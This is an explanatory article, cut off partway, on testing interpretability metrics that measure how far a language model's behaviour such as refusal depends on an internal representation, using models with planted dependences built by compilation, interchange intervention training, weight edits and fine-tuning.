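# Testing measures of how far a behaviour depends on a representation, using models with planted dependences

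## What is a coupling metric, and why test it on a model whose answer is known?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In doing so, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Mechanistic interpretability studies how these activations give rise to the model's behaviour. In this field, a coupling metric is a number meant to express how strongly a behaviour depends on something the model represents internally. For example, a developer might want to know how far a chat model's refusals depend on its internal representation of whether a request is harmful.

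Nobody knows how strongly a behaviour in an ordinary model truly depends on a representation, so researchers can't check whether a metric measures it correctly. They therefore build models in which they set the dependence themselves. In some they plant a dependence, so that the model uses the representation to produce the behaviour. Others have a planted non-dependence, meaning that the representation is present in the activations but has no effect on the behaviour. A set of such models is a testbed for metrics.

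### Activations, directions and subspaces

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer maintains a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it twice, once through an attention module, which moves information between positions, and once through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single position. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after three layers as a plain sum:

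h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

Here h₀ is the vector for the input token, and a and m are what each layer's attention module and MLP add. The stream is a running sum, so whatever an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it. This is one reason to expect these models to contain unused information.

Researchers often look for a concept along a direction, a fixed pattern of weights v over the numbers in the stream. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a single value, v·h, for how strongly the concept is present. Several directions taken together form a subspace. It is a working hypothesis that models store concepts this way, and Barez and colleagues list counterexamples. They also describe a second hypothesis, superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than its stream has dimensions.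 The directions then have to overlap a little, so a push along one disturbs others.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness by taking the difference between a model's average internal state over harmful instructions and its average over harmless ones.

### Information present and information used

A property is present in a model if someone can recover it from the activations. The model uses the property if later computation reads it and the behaviour changes as a result.

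Two chat models can refuse exactly the same test requests for different reasons. In one, the middle layers encode harmfulness and the later layers refuse when the encoded value is high. The other encodes harmfulness just as clearly, but its refusals depend on something cruder, such as the presence of alarming words. If every harmful request in the test set contains an alarming word, nobody can tell from the responses which model is which. The models behave differently when a user asks how to kill the lights in a room, or describes a poison without naming it. If a safety team sharpened the harmfulness encoding, only the first model's refusals would change.

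Real chat models seem to lie between these two. Zhao and colleagues studied three models from the Llama and Qwen families at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, the internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful, even for requests the models wrongly accepted or refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing tokens of the chat template, the states grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests could cause refusals, so the encoding has some influence on the behaviour. Yet certain jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness encoding.

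Training can also change how much a model uses a representation without making that representation more readable. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Harmfulness was already readable before post-training and did not become systematically more readable afterwards. But in all 18 pairs, post-training increased how much more the MLPs pushed the stream towards refusal words on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

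Neither study establishes how strongly any given model's refusals depend on the encoding. The steering result shows that pushing along the direction can cause a refusal, but it doesn't show that ordinary refusals happen that way.

A toy model makes the distinction exact. Suppose a request is either harmful (1) or harmless (0), the hidden state is a pair (f, g) in which both numbers are copies of that label, and the refusal score is 3f. A classifier can read harmfulness perfectly from either f or g, but the refusal score depends only on f. Raising f from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 3, while raising g leaves it unchanged.

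Watching the toy run cannot reveal this, because f equals g on every natural input, so the rules 3f, 3g and 2f + g all give the same outputs. To tell them apart, someone has to set f and g to different values by hand or read the rule itself. A linear classifier trained on both, with the usual penalty on large weights, classifies perfectly but doesn't give the right number. It weights f and g equally, so its direction is the diagonal between them. A step of length 1 along that diagonal raises the refusal score by about 2.1, against 3 for a step of the same length along f, because the model uses only the f part of the diagonal.

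Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, measured the gap between reading a variable from a model and moving the model's answer with it. The study used six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models released with snapshots from throughout their training. Small classifiers read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest snapshot tested, with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one) of at least 0.990 at every size. Xun then added the classifier's direction to the stream and compared the effect on the model's answer with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of 48 combinations of size and snapshot, the effect fell within the range that random directions produced. This is a single-author preprint, and it tried one kind of push at one site. The null results could mean that the models don't use the variable, or that they read it along a different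 direction from the one the classifier found, as in the toy.

Coupling is how much a behaviour changes when the content of one representation changes and everything else feeding into the behaviour stays fixed, counting only effects that pass through the computation the model performs on ordinary inputs. In the toy, it is 3 for f and 0 for g. Not everyone uses the term this way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to a prompt-by-prompt statistic linking internal classifier scores to a model's verbal output, and such a link can exist without any causal dependence.

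### Seven families of metric

Researchers have tried to get at coupling, or at something near it, in seven main ways:

- A probe metric is the accuracy of a small classifier trained on the activations. Can the property be read here at all?
- An overlap metric compares the direction or subspace that carries the property with the one that drives the behaviour. Do the two line up?
- Erasure metrics record how behaviour changes once a researcher has removed the property from the activations. Does the behaviour need it?
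- In patching, a researcher copies an internal state from one run into another, say from a harmful request into a harmless one. Does the behaviour follow the copied state?
- Learned-subspace metrics, of which distributed alignment search (DAS) is the best known, train a subspace until patching it produces the outputs that a hypothesis predicts. Is there a subspace that acts as the hypothesised variable would?
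- A gradient metric is the slope of the behaviour with respect to the activations. How fast would the behaviour change if the representation moved slightly?
- Weight metrics need only the model's parameters. Do later layers have connections that read this direction?

In the toy model, a probe scores perfectly on both f and g. Patching, the gradient and the weights all give 3 for f and 0 for g. Erasing f makes the refusal score constant, while erasing g does not change it. But the toy model has one layer and a linear rule. A transformer has dozens of layers, nonlinear responses and overlapping directions, so each family of metrics can fail in its own way.

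### Why agreement between metrics does not validate them

When several metrics agree on an ordinary model, their agreement supports the result only to the extent that their errors would be independent. In the toy model, g has perfect probe accuracy and a perfect correlation with the refusal score. Both metrics wrongly indicate that g matters, because neither separates g from f.

Causal metrics can share a fault too. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined how researchers score a circuit, a set of components and connections that is supposed to produce a behaviour. The standard test replaces the signals outside the circuit with zeros, averages or activations from other prompts, and measures how well the model's output is preserved. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see whether the score ranked higher the one that better reproduced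 the full model's answers on fresh prompts. Among circuits that four automated search methods had found in language models, a score based on the distance between output distributions ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. Scores based on logit differences and on probability differences also misranked circuits.

All three scores came from the same altered runs, so agreement among them would have been weak confirmation. When Geng and colleagues put some of the full model's own signals back, 96 of 100 selected persistent errors reversed, which suggests that the replacement step was a shared source of the errors. Their comparison is also limited, because they judged which circuit was better by its answers under one fixed kind of replacement. But some of their tests used small models with known mechanisms, and the failure there was sometimes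 severe. On one such model, with zeros as the replacement, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7 per cent of the pairs that compared the known circuit with an altered one. The circuits it wrongly ranked higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits they were paired with.

Disagreement between metrics is no easier to interpret than agreement. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that several distinct features can each appear to influence one behaviour, with no principled way to pick out the true cause. If two metrics favour different features, the researcher still does not know which feature the behaviour depends on. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) make a more general point in *INTERPBENCH*. Validating a procedure for checking circuits requires testing whether it can tell true circuits from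 false ones, but the true circuits are unknown in the models people care about. Agreement between metrics with different weaknesses would still provide some evidence, but finding out which metrics have different weaknesses requires models whose answers are known.

### The cases a testbed needs

A testbed that held only planted dependences would be easy to beat: a metric that always reported a strong link would get every model right. At least five cases are needed, and the toy has a version of each. (The absent case adds a third number, n, which holds only noise.)

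| Case | In the refusal example | In the toy | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Refusals run through the harmfulness encoding | Output 3f; measure f | 3 |
| Present but unused | The encoding is readable; refusals come from elsewhere | Output 3f; measure g | 0 |
| Absent | No harmfulness encoding at the site | Output 3f; measure n | 0 |
| Used, with a backup | Two encodings, either of them enough for refusal | Output 3 × the larger of f and g; measure f | Depends on the question |
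| Used to a graded degree | Refusals lean on the encoding weakly in some models, heavily in others | Output c × f, with c from 0 to 3; measure f | c |

A metric can fail even in the absent case. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a study of metrics for learned representations, requires a metric to give a score of about 0 to an encoder that carries no information, and shows that metrics can violate this requirement when samples are few relative to the size of the representation. In interpretability work, the representation often has more dimensions than there are samples. With 4,000 dimensions and 500 prompts, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling of those prompts, even a random one, and the problem shows up only when the classifier is tested on new prompts.

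Backups cause a different problem, because the correct reading depends on the question being asked. On a harmful request, f and g are both 1 and the refusal score is 3. Setting f to 0 leaves the score at 3, since g takes over, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. On a harmless request, f and g are both 0, and copying in f = 1 raises the score to 3. Deleting f therefore suggests that refusal doesn't depend on it, while inserting f suggests full dependence. In the vocabulary of Barez and colleagues, f is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. They also warn that a model may have been using erased information even if the behaviour survives, because a redundant copy or another pathway can keep the behaviour going. Whoever builds the testbed must therefore decide whether a metric is supposed to measure necessity or sufficiency before marking it wrong.

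### Scoring a metric

The simplest test is detection, which checks whether the metric can distinguish models that use the representation from models that don't. A false positive is a high score where there is no dependence, and a false negative is a low score where there is one. We can count these errors because we know which models have the dependence. *LLM GerryMandering (2026)*, from the neighbouring field of auditing models' answers, uses the same logic. In data with no planted effect, every effect a method flags is a false positive, and in data with planted effects, one can also count how many of them the method finds.

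The numbers of false positives and false negatives both depend on the cut-off between high and low scores. Suppose a metric gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to four models with a planted dependence, and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to four without. A cut-off of 0.4 gives one false positive and one false negative, while a cut-off of 0.55 gives only the false negative. AUROC doesn't need a cut-off. Xun used the same statistic to grade classifiers, but here the items ranked are models (or sites within models) instead of prompts. There are 16 ways to pair a model that has the dependence with one that doesn't, and the dependent model scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

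Gupta and colleagues scored five circuit-discovery methods this way on 16 small transformers with known circuits, ranking connections inside each model. In earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, two of the methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, had performed about equally well. On the models with known circuits, ACDC did clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

How informative an AUROC is depends on the negative cases used to compute it. A probe metric gives the maximum score to any model in which the property is readable. Its AUROC is 1.0 when the negatives are models that lack the property, but 0.5 when they are models that have the property without using it, because these get the same score as models that do use it. With an equal mix of the two kinds of negative, the AUROC is 0.75, which looks respectable even though the metric cannot detect whether a model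 uses the property. Each kind of negative therefore needs its own AUROC.

Detection also ignores the size of the scores, because AUROC depends only on their order. If the true strengths are 1, 2 and 3 and a metric returns 1, 4 and 9, the ranking is correct, but a dependence twice as strong gets four times the score. The graded models test for calibration, which means that the score doubles when the dependence doubles and is zero when there is none.

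The choice of behavioural measure also matters. Suppose the refusal score is in log-odds, and the encoding moves it from 0 to 4 in one model and from 0 to 8 in another. The second dependence is twice as strong, but the two look almost equal when measured as a probability of refusal, which rises from 50 to about 98 per cent in the first model and from 50 to nearly 100 per cent in the second.

Barez and colleagues propose measuring calibration as the average gap between the effect a method estimates and the effect an intervention then produces. This formula works on any model, but on an ordinary model it checks one metric against another, because it treats the intervention's result as the truth, and interventions can mislead. On the graded models, we instead compare the estimate with c, which the builder chose.

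## How is a dependence, or its absence, built into a model?

A metric's score on a testbed means little unless the labels are right. If a builder labels refusal as depending on harmfulness with a strength of 3, the way they built the model has to make that true.

Training a model to give chosen answers plants a behaviour, but many different internal computations can produce the same behaviour. To plant a dependence, the builder also has to control which internal state the answers come from. Builders try to do this in four main ways: writing the weights directly, training the network on patched runs, editing an existing model, and fine-tuning a model on data that follow a known rule. Writing the weights by hand gives exact labels for the dependences but very unnatural models, while fine-tuning gives natural models about which the builder knows little except how they behave.

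### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. An operation that acts on each token separately, such as checking whether it is an "x", becomes an MLP. An operation that selects some positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head.

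The running example computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The program marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not, selects all positions up to the current one, and averages their marks. For the input x, a, c, x it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with one node per operation.
2. It lists the values each node can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
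3. It translates each node separately into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-built blocks. For inputs that fall into categories, the MLP is simply a lookup table.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that everything runs in the right order.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them through the whole network.
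6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled example has a stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark for "x", and one holds the answer. An MLP writes the mark, and then an attention head reads it and writes the answer. Nothing removes the input dimension for "x", so after the MLP the stream holds the same fact twice, but the rest of the network reads only the mark. This is the toy model of the previous section in an actual transformer, with the mark as f and the input dimension as g. After the MLP has run, raising the mark at the second token from 0 to 1 changes the last answer from 1/2 to 3/4, while raising the input dimension there leaves it at 1/2. The answer's dependence on the mark, and not on the input dimension, follows from the program, so no experiment is needed to establish it. A builder can also set the strength of the dependence with a constant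 in the program.

Compiled models are less realistic than trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of their weights and activations are zero and that no features overlap. Each feature also lies along a single coordinate, so a metric could succeed by examining coordinates one at a time. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the coordinates to prevent this. Their models also lack the normalisation step that real transformers apply to the residual stream, and RASP cannot express a computation that only makes some token more likely. They advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement. Failure is more informative, although they concede that some methods might rely on properties that only real models have.

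Compiled models may differ from trained ones less in their programs than in their weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed the compilation process, extracting programs from small trained transformers. They often recovered simple RASP programs from models that could handle inputs longer than those seen in training. The tasks were algorithmic or involved formal languages, so the results provide little evidence about how a chat model comes to refuse a request.

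Lindner and colleagues also tried to make compiled models more natural by training a matrix that compresses the stream into fewer dimensions. They trained it to make the compressed model match the original's output at every layer as well as its final answers. The "x" example shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing performance. A program that sorts numbers kept nearly perfect accuracy too, but the outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean they pointed the same way). The original used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed model seems to have stored the position as a single number, so the compiler's labels no longer applied.

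### Training on patched runs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary network and train the mechanism into it. The builder first writes a causal model, a small set of variables with rules for computing each from the others, and assigns each variable V to a group of neurons Π(V). Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s. Both the causal model C and the network N process the base, but with V, or the neurons assigned to it, set to the value it would have on the source. Interchange intervention training (IIT) penalises any difference between the two outputs:

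L_IIT = Σ over b, s of Loss[ C(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s) ]

A small example from the same paper shows what this adds to ordinary training. A network should answer "true" only when both its inputs are true (1 rather than 0). It has two hidden values, and the builder wants each to stand for one input:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. It gets all four inputs right, since the sum is 1.05 when both variables are true and at most 0.55 otherwise. Copying h₁ from a source in which only x₁ is true into a base in which only x₂ is true should also give "true", because both variables are then true in the causal model. But the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95 and answers "false". Each hidden value normally includes a small contribution from the other input, and without those contributions the sum stays below the threshold. Over all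 possible swaps, the network agrees with the causal model in 26 cases out of 32, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25 per cent. A single IIT update raises this to 100 per cent without changing any of the network's answers when nothing is swapped.

If the loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, every swap of V has the effect that the causal model predicts. In practice, builders sample pairs and stop when the accuracy is high enough. The choice of neurons also matters. When Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, assigning the variable to neurons in early layers gave worse results than assigning it to neurons in layer 6 or later.

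### Why plain IIT leaks

IIT swaps only neurons that have a role in the causal model, so the loss does not constrain what happens when someone changes the others. This is a serious gap for a testbed, because those other neurons are the ones the behaviour is meant not to depend on.

Gupta and colleagues explain the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. As an illustration of how this can go wrong, suppose the circuit node computes 3x + 2, the two spare nodes compute x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. The spare nodes cancel, so the output is right both on ordinary inputs and when the circuit node is swapped. But if the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping only the spare node that computes x changes the output from 5 to 9. The IIT loss is zero even though that node can affect the output, so a metric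 that reported an effect for it would be correct and the label "unused" would be wrong.

Strict IIT, the method that Gupta and colleagues propose, adds a term for every node U that has no role:

L_strict = Σ over b, s of Loss[ y_b, N(b; U ← s) ]

Here y_b is the correct answer for the base. The answer should stay the same whatever the builder copies into a spare node. The full training also includes a behaviour loss on runs without a swap, and a weight for each of the three terms.

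This still leaves ways for spare nodes to affect the output. A spare node can contribute a constant, since swapping a constant for itself changes nothing. Its contribution may also vary on inputs unlike those in training. Swapping spare nodes one at a time may also hide their effect. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Anders and Garriga-Alonso speculate that two spare attention heads could both help with the answer while a later MLP discards whichever one disagrees. They therefore swap a random subset of the spare nodes at each step, including each node with a probability of 50 per cent, so that one spare node can't reliably make up for another that has been swapped.

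### How the InterpBench models were made and checked

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues made with Strict IIT. For 85 of them, the causal model is a transformer that Tracr compiled from a program. The other follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs for the project, and the other 59 come from *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), a larger set of programs for testing interpretability methods.

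Each new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled one usually has one or two, so some heads are spare. The builders mapped each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each compiled MLP to the MLP in the same layer. They trained the 16 main models until, on held-out inputs, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent and swapping a spare node never changed the output.

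They then replaced single nodes in three ways and recorded how often the output changed. When they swapped in a node's activation from another input, spare nodes had an effect close to zero, and the largest in any of the 16 models was 9 per cent. Spare nodes often had much larger effects in models trained with plain IIT. Replacing a node with its average activation gave almost the same result as swapping, which is reassuring because the training had never used averages. But when they replaced a node with zeros, a spare node changed the output in 43 per cent of runs in one model and 100 per cent in another.

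Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but they note that many researchers consider zeros unreliable. A constant contribution would produce this pattern. It would not count as coupling, but an erasure metric that used zeros would still show a dependence.

Spare nodes that pass the test one by one can fail it when all are replaced at once. With averages as the replacements, accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. On a model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, the same task that Tracr compiles exactly, accuracy fell to zero when answers off by 0.05 or more counted as wrong. With a tolerance of 0.25 it was 84 per cent, but that is a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops partly to the replacements pushing a model far from its usual activations. The 69 models added later were trained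 with a revised method that uses the random subsets of Anders and Garriga-Alonso.

The labels are also coarse. InterpBench lists the connections in each circuit, but its models were trained with Strict IIT only at the level of whole heads and MLPs. When Geng and colleagues reused ten of the models, they found that copying only the listed connections could leave out contributions that the circuit needs. They had to keep every outgoing connection of each circuit node, and the resulting circuits agreed with the full models on 97.33 to 100 per cent of answers. The greater difficulty for coupling metrics is that nobody has labelled directions, so the labels don't identify which part of a head's output a model depends on. Gupta and colleagues list training at the level of subspaces as future work.

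Some of the tasks are also too simple. One program in TracrBench checks whether a number is prime with a single lookup, so it has no intermediate variable for anything to depend on. Anders and Garriga-Alonso warn that some of the InterpBench tasks they reviewed are pure memorisation and that others don't work as intended. They judged five of the public models the most robust. Two of those are the models that had the lowest accuracy when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the spare nodes. This may mean that a mechanism is harder to isolate when the task requires real computation.

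Strict IIT produces clearly more realistic models than Tracr. For the "x" task, Gupta and colleagues compared each model's weight distribution with that of a normally trained model, using a measure on which 0 means identical. The model compiled with Tracr scored 6.87 and the Strict IIT model 0.16. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also starts from compiled models, which it notes use only all-or-nothing attention, and translates them into transformers whose weight distribution resembles that of a trained model.

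A model with natural-looking weights can still have an unnatural mechanism. In the InterpBench model for the name task, swapping a circuit node changed the answer in 48 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the node. In GPT-2 small, the language model in which researchers first described that circuit, swapping a circuit node changed the answer in 2.8 per cent of runs on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for nodes outside the circuit. In ordinarily trained models, dependence may be far weaker at any one node and spread across more nodes.

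### Several circuits in one MLP

Each main InterpBench model performs one task, whereas real models reuse their parts across tasks. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore trained transformers to perform several tasks, such as checking whether parentheses balance and removing repeated letters. A token at the start of the input indicates the task. The circuits for these tasks use separate attention heads but share MLPs. They hoped that single neurons would respond to unrelated things, as they do in real models, but the project ended before anyone could test this.

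A random string of parentheses is almost never balanced, so a model that always answers "no" is right about 99 per cent of the time. Swapping a state between two unbalanced strings also rarely changes the correct answer, so the intervention loss provides little training signal. Training therefore required a dataset built to include many balanced strings, along with strings that fail for different reasons.

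They also raise a problem with any trained testbed. If an interpretability method doesn't find the features that the builder tried to plant, the method could be at fault, or the training could have failed to plant them. With a compiled model, the builder can check whether the features are there by reading the weights.

### Editing a pretrained model

Another approach is to leave a trained model as it is and add something to it. Suppose v is the harmfulness direction at some layer and h is the residual stream there. A builder can add one unit to the next MLP that computes

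u = max(0, v·h)

and set all its outgoing weights to zero. The unit's value tracks harmfulness, so a probe can read it, but it affects nothing. Every output of the model stays exactly the same, and the correct coupling for u is 0.

A silent unit is a harder test. The builder keeps the outgoing weights but subtracts a threshold from v·h that is higher than any value v·h reaches on natural inputs, so the unit stays off in ordinary use. An intervention that pushes the stream far enough along v switches the unit on and changes the answer. A metric that shows a dependence on this unit is wrong, because the pathway is active only under intervention. The label of no dependence could be wrong too, since some untested input might exceed the threshold.

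Placing the unused copy in the stream itself takes more care. The builder can add a dimension that no later layer reads, but most transformers divide the stream by its overall size before each layer. A large value in the new dimension would shrink the values in the others, so the builder has to leave the new dimension out when calculating the size.

To plant a dependence instead, the builder can add u directly to the refusal score with strength c. The coupling to u is then exactly c, but the original model already depended on harmfulness to some extent, and the edit doesn't show how much. The builder does know the difference between the two models, so as long as u is above zero, a metric applied to v should be higher by c in the edited model than in the original.

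These edits are easy to make and exact, and they leave the rest of the model as natural as it was before. The added unit, however, is artificial. An inert unit is easy to recognise from its outgoing weights, while unused information in a real model is scattered among features that matter. Exact negatives are still useful. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a class of spurious features passes the tests that compare a network with a causal model, and that DAS finds such features in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

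### Fine-tuning on data that follow a rule

The most natural models come from ordinary fine-tuning. The builder chooses a rule, labels a set of prompts with it and trains the model until it gives those answers. Researchers often do this to make model organisms, which are language models fine-tuned to show a chosen behaviour for testing methods. The builder can check the behaviour directly, but the training doesn't determine which internal representation underlies it.

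The most direct evidence on this comes from Geiger and colleagues, who compared IIT with data augmentation on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The augmentation swapped phrases between input sentences and labelled the results with the causal model. Both kinds of training relied on the same rule, but augmentation produced perfect answers with very low interchange intervention accuracy, while IIT brought both measures close to 100 per cent. The model trained on augmented data may have held the variable somewhere else or in another form, but it would have been wrong to label the model as depending on the variable at the site the builder had chosen.

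Sometimes augmenting the data works almost as well as IIT. In another of their tasks, an image shows four handwritten digits, one of which indicates which other digit to report. Augmentation gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 92.00 per cent on test images, against 94.85 per cent for IIT and 20.60 per cent for standard training. But that network processes neighbouring parts of an image together, which already keeps the four digits apart, whereas a language model has no such separation between harmfulness and alarming words.

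The digit task also shows that making a variable readable doesn't make the network use it. Geiger and colleagues trained classifiers to read the digits from the assigned neurons, and this training also changed the network. Interchange intervention accuracy on the test images was 20.50 per cent, practically the same as without the classifiers.

Even the behaviour is certain only on inputs that resemble the training data. The standard network gave the right answer on 99.10 per cent of training images but on none of the test images, which contained unseen combinations of digits and positions.

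### An illustration: twin models with matched refusal rates

The following design is an illustration, not a published experiment. It combines these methods to produce the two chat models from the previous section: a harmfulness twin, whose refusals depend on its encoding of harmfulness, and a word twin, whose refusals depend on a list of alarming words.

Both twins begin as the same chat model. The builder picks a middle layer and the last token of the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that internal states group by harmfulness. The builder then freezes the weights up to that layer and trains only the later layers. The activations at that layer and token are therefore identical in both twins, and any probe on them is equally accurate in both.

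The builder finds the harmfulness direction v as Zhao and colleagues did, by taking the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, but keeps alarming words equally common in both sets. The builder finds a word direction w the same way, by comparing prompts with and without alarming words while keeping harmful prompts equally common in both sets. The builder needs a layer where v and w are nearly at right angles, because otherwise a swap along one will also change the activation along the other.

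**The target.** Let H be 1 for a harmful request and W be 1 for a request with an alarming word. The models open every answer with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the refusal score is the logit difference between the two, which equals the log-odds of refusing. This also means that nobody has to write harmful answers as training data. The builder trains the score towards

t(H, W) = c·H + (4 − c)·W − 2

The harmfulness twin has c = 4 and the word twin has c = 0. Values in between give graded models. The table shows the target scores and the refusal rates that follow from them.

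| Request | c = 4 | c = 2 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming word ("How do I poison my neighbour's dog?") | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) | 2 (88%) |
| Harmful, no alarming word ("What could I put in my neighbour's dog's bowl so it never wakes up?") | 2 (88%) | 0 (50%) | −2 (12%) |
| Harmless, alarming word ("How do I kill the lights in this room?") | −2 (12%) | 0 (50%) | 2 (88%) |
| Harmless, no alarming word ("How do I bake bread?") | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) |

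With equal numbers of the four types, every model refuses half the time, whatever the value of c. On a test set with only the top and bottom rows, all the models have the same refusal rate on each prompt.

All models train on the same prompts, with equal numbers of each type. The two middle rows are essential because in the other two, H and W are equal and the target doesn't depend on c.

Labelling some of the middle prompts by harmfulness and the rest by the word would be a simpler way to vary the strength of the dependence, but the model might then follow harmfulness on some topics and the word on others. The dependence would look partial on average even though it was all or nothing in each case.

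**Intervention loss.** Each training step takes a base prompt b and a source prompt s of the same length. The loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the target, added up over four runs:

| What the builder copies from the source | Target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | t(H_b, W_b) |
| The component along v | t(H_s, W_b) |
| The component along w | t(H_b, W_s) |
| A random subset of everything else at that layer | t(H_b, W_b) |

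In the word twin, copying the component along v should have no effect, because H has weight 0. The last run covers the remaining directions at the chosen token and the states at all other tokens. Without it, the harmfulness twin could get harmfulness from an earlier word in the prompt instead of from v.

**Held-out counterfactual prompts** come in pairs that differ in one respect, on topics absent from training. Changing "kill the lights" to "dim the lights" removes the alarming word but leaves the request harmless, so only the word twin's score should change. Changing the target of a poison from rats in one's own cellar to a neighbour's dog makes the request harmful but keeps the alarming word, so only the harmfulness twin's score should change. Testing the word twin also requires prompts with alarming words that are not on its list. If it refuses those too, it has learned something like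 an alarming tone, which is closer to harmfulness than the builder intended.

After training, the builder should check that the model has the planted dependence. On held-out pairs, a swap along v from a harmless to a harmful prompt should raise the score by c, and a swap along w should raise it by 4 − c when the prompts differ in the alarming word. Changes of the same length in random directions should not affect the score. Because training used only swaps, the builder should also try replacing components with their averages, and replacing everything except v and w at once, a kind of test that some InterpBench models failed. It also helps to compare the model with one trained on the same prompts without the three intervention runs. If that model responds to swaps in the same way, the data alone were enough to produce the dependence. The builder should repeat the whole procedure from several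 random starting points, because Gupta and colleagues found that results on some tasks varied a lot between runs of Strict IIT.

Two problems would remain even if every check succeeded. A single direction may not separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly, in which case no amount of training can make every swap work, though a small subspace might do better. The swaps can also create combinations that no real prompt produces, such as a bread recipe with a high harmfulness value. The network could learn to handle these through a separate route that ordinary prompts never activate, so the builder should compare which later units are active in swapped and ordinary runs.

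The labels also depend on patching, which is used both to train the twins and to check them. A patching metric would have an unfair advantage on these twins, so tests of such a metric should include compiled or edited models, whose labels come from the weights.

### The constructions compared

| Construction | What it guarantees | Realism | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled weights (Tracr) | The exact mechanism, including which copies of a variable have no effect | Low: mostly zero weights, no overlapping features, small algorithmic tasks | A metric succeeds by exploiting the tidy layout; compression breaks the labels |
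| IIT | At zero loss, swapping an assigned variable has the effect the causal model predicts | Medium: trained weights, but a mechanism chosen by the builder | Neurons without a role still affect the answer |
| Strict IIT (InterpBench) | As for IIT, and swapping the spare nodes tested has no effect on task inputs | Medium: similar weights to trained models, but small models with unusually concentrated circuits | Constant contributions, and spare nodes that matter when replaced together |
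| Editing a pretrained model | The exact effect of the added unit, and unchanged behaviour if the unit is inert | High for the model, low for the added unit | The model's original dependence stays unknown; an inert unit is easy to spot |
| Fine-tuning on rule-labelled data | The behaviour, on inputs like the training data | High | The behaviour runs through a different representation from the one on the label |

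## Can probes, subspace overlap or erasure tell a used representation from an unused one?

A probe is equally accurate on the harmfulness twin and the word twin, so its accuracy can't show which twin's refusals depend on harmfulness. But the builder made the twins match in this way on purpose, and ordinary training might not produce such a match. If training removed representations that a network didn't use, a high probe score would be decent evidence of use.

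### Probes on planted negatives

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on small networks, simpler than today's language models. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained one network only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer, and a comparison network on an equally large sample of the unrestricted data. They then froze both networks and trained a small classifier to tell past from present tense in new sentences, using different verbs for training and testing so that it couldn't memorise the verbs.

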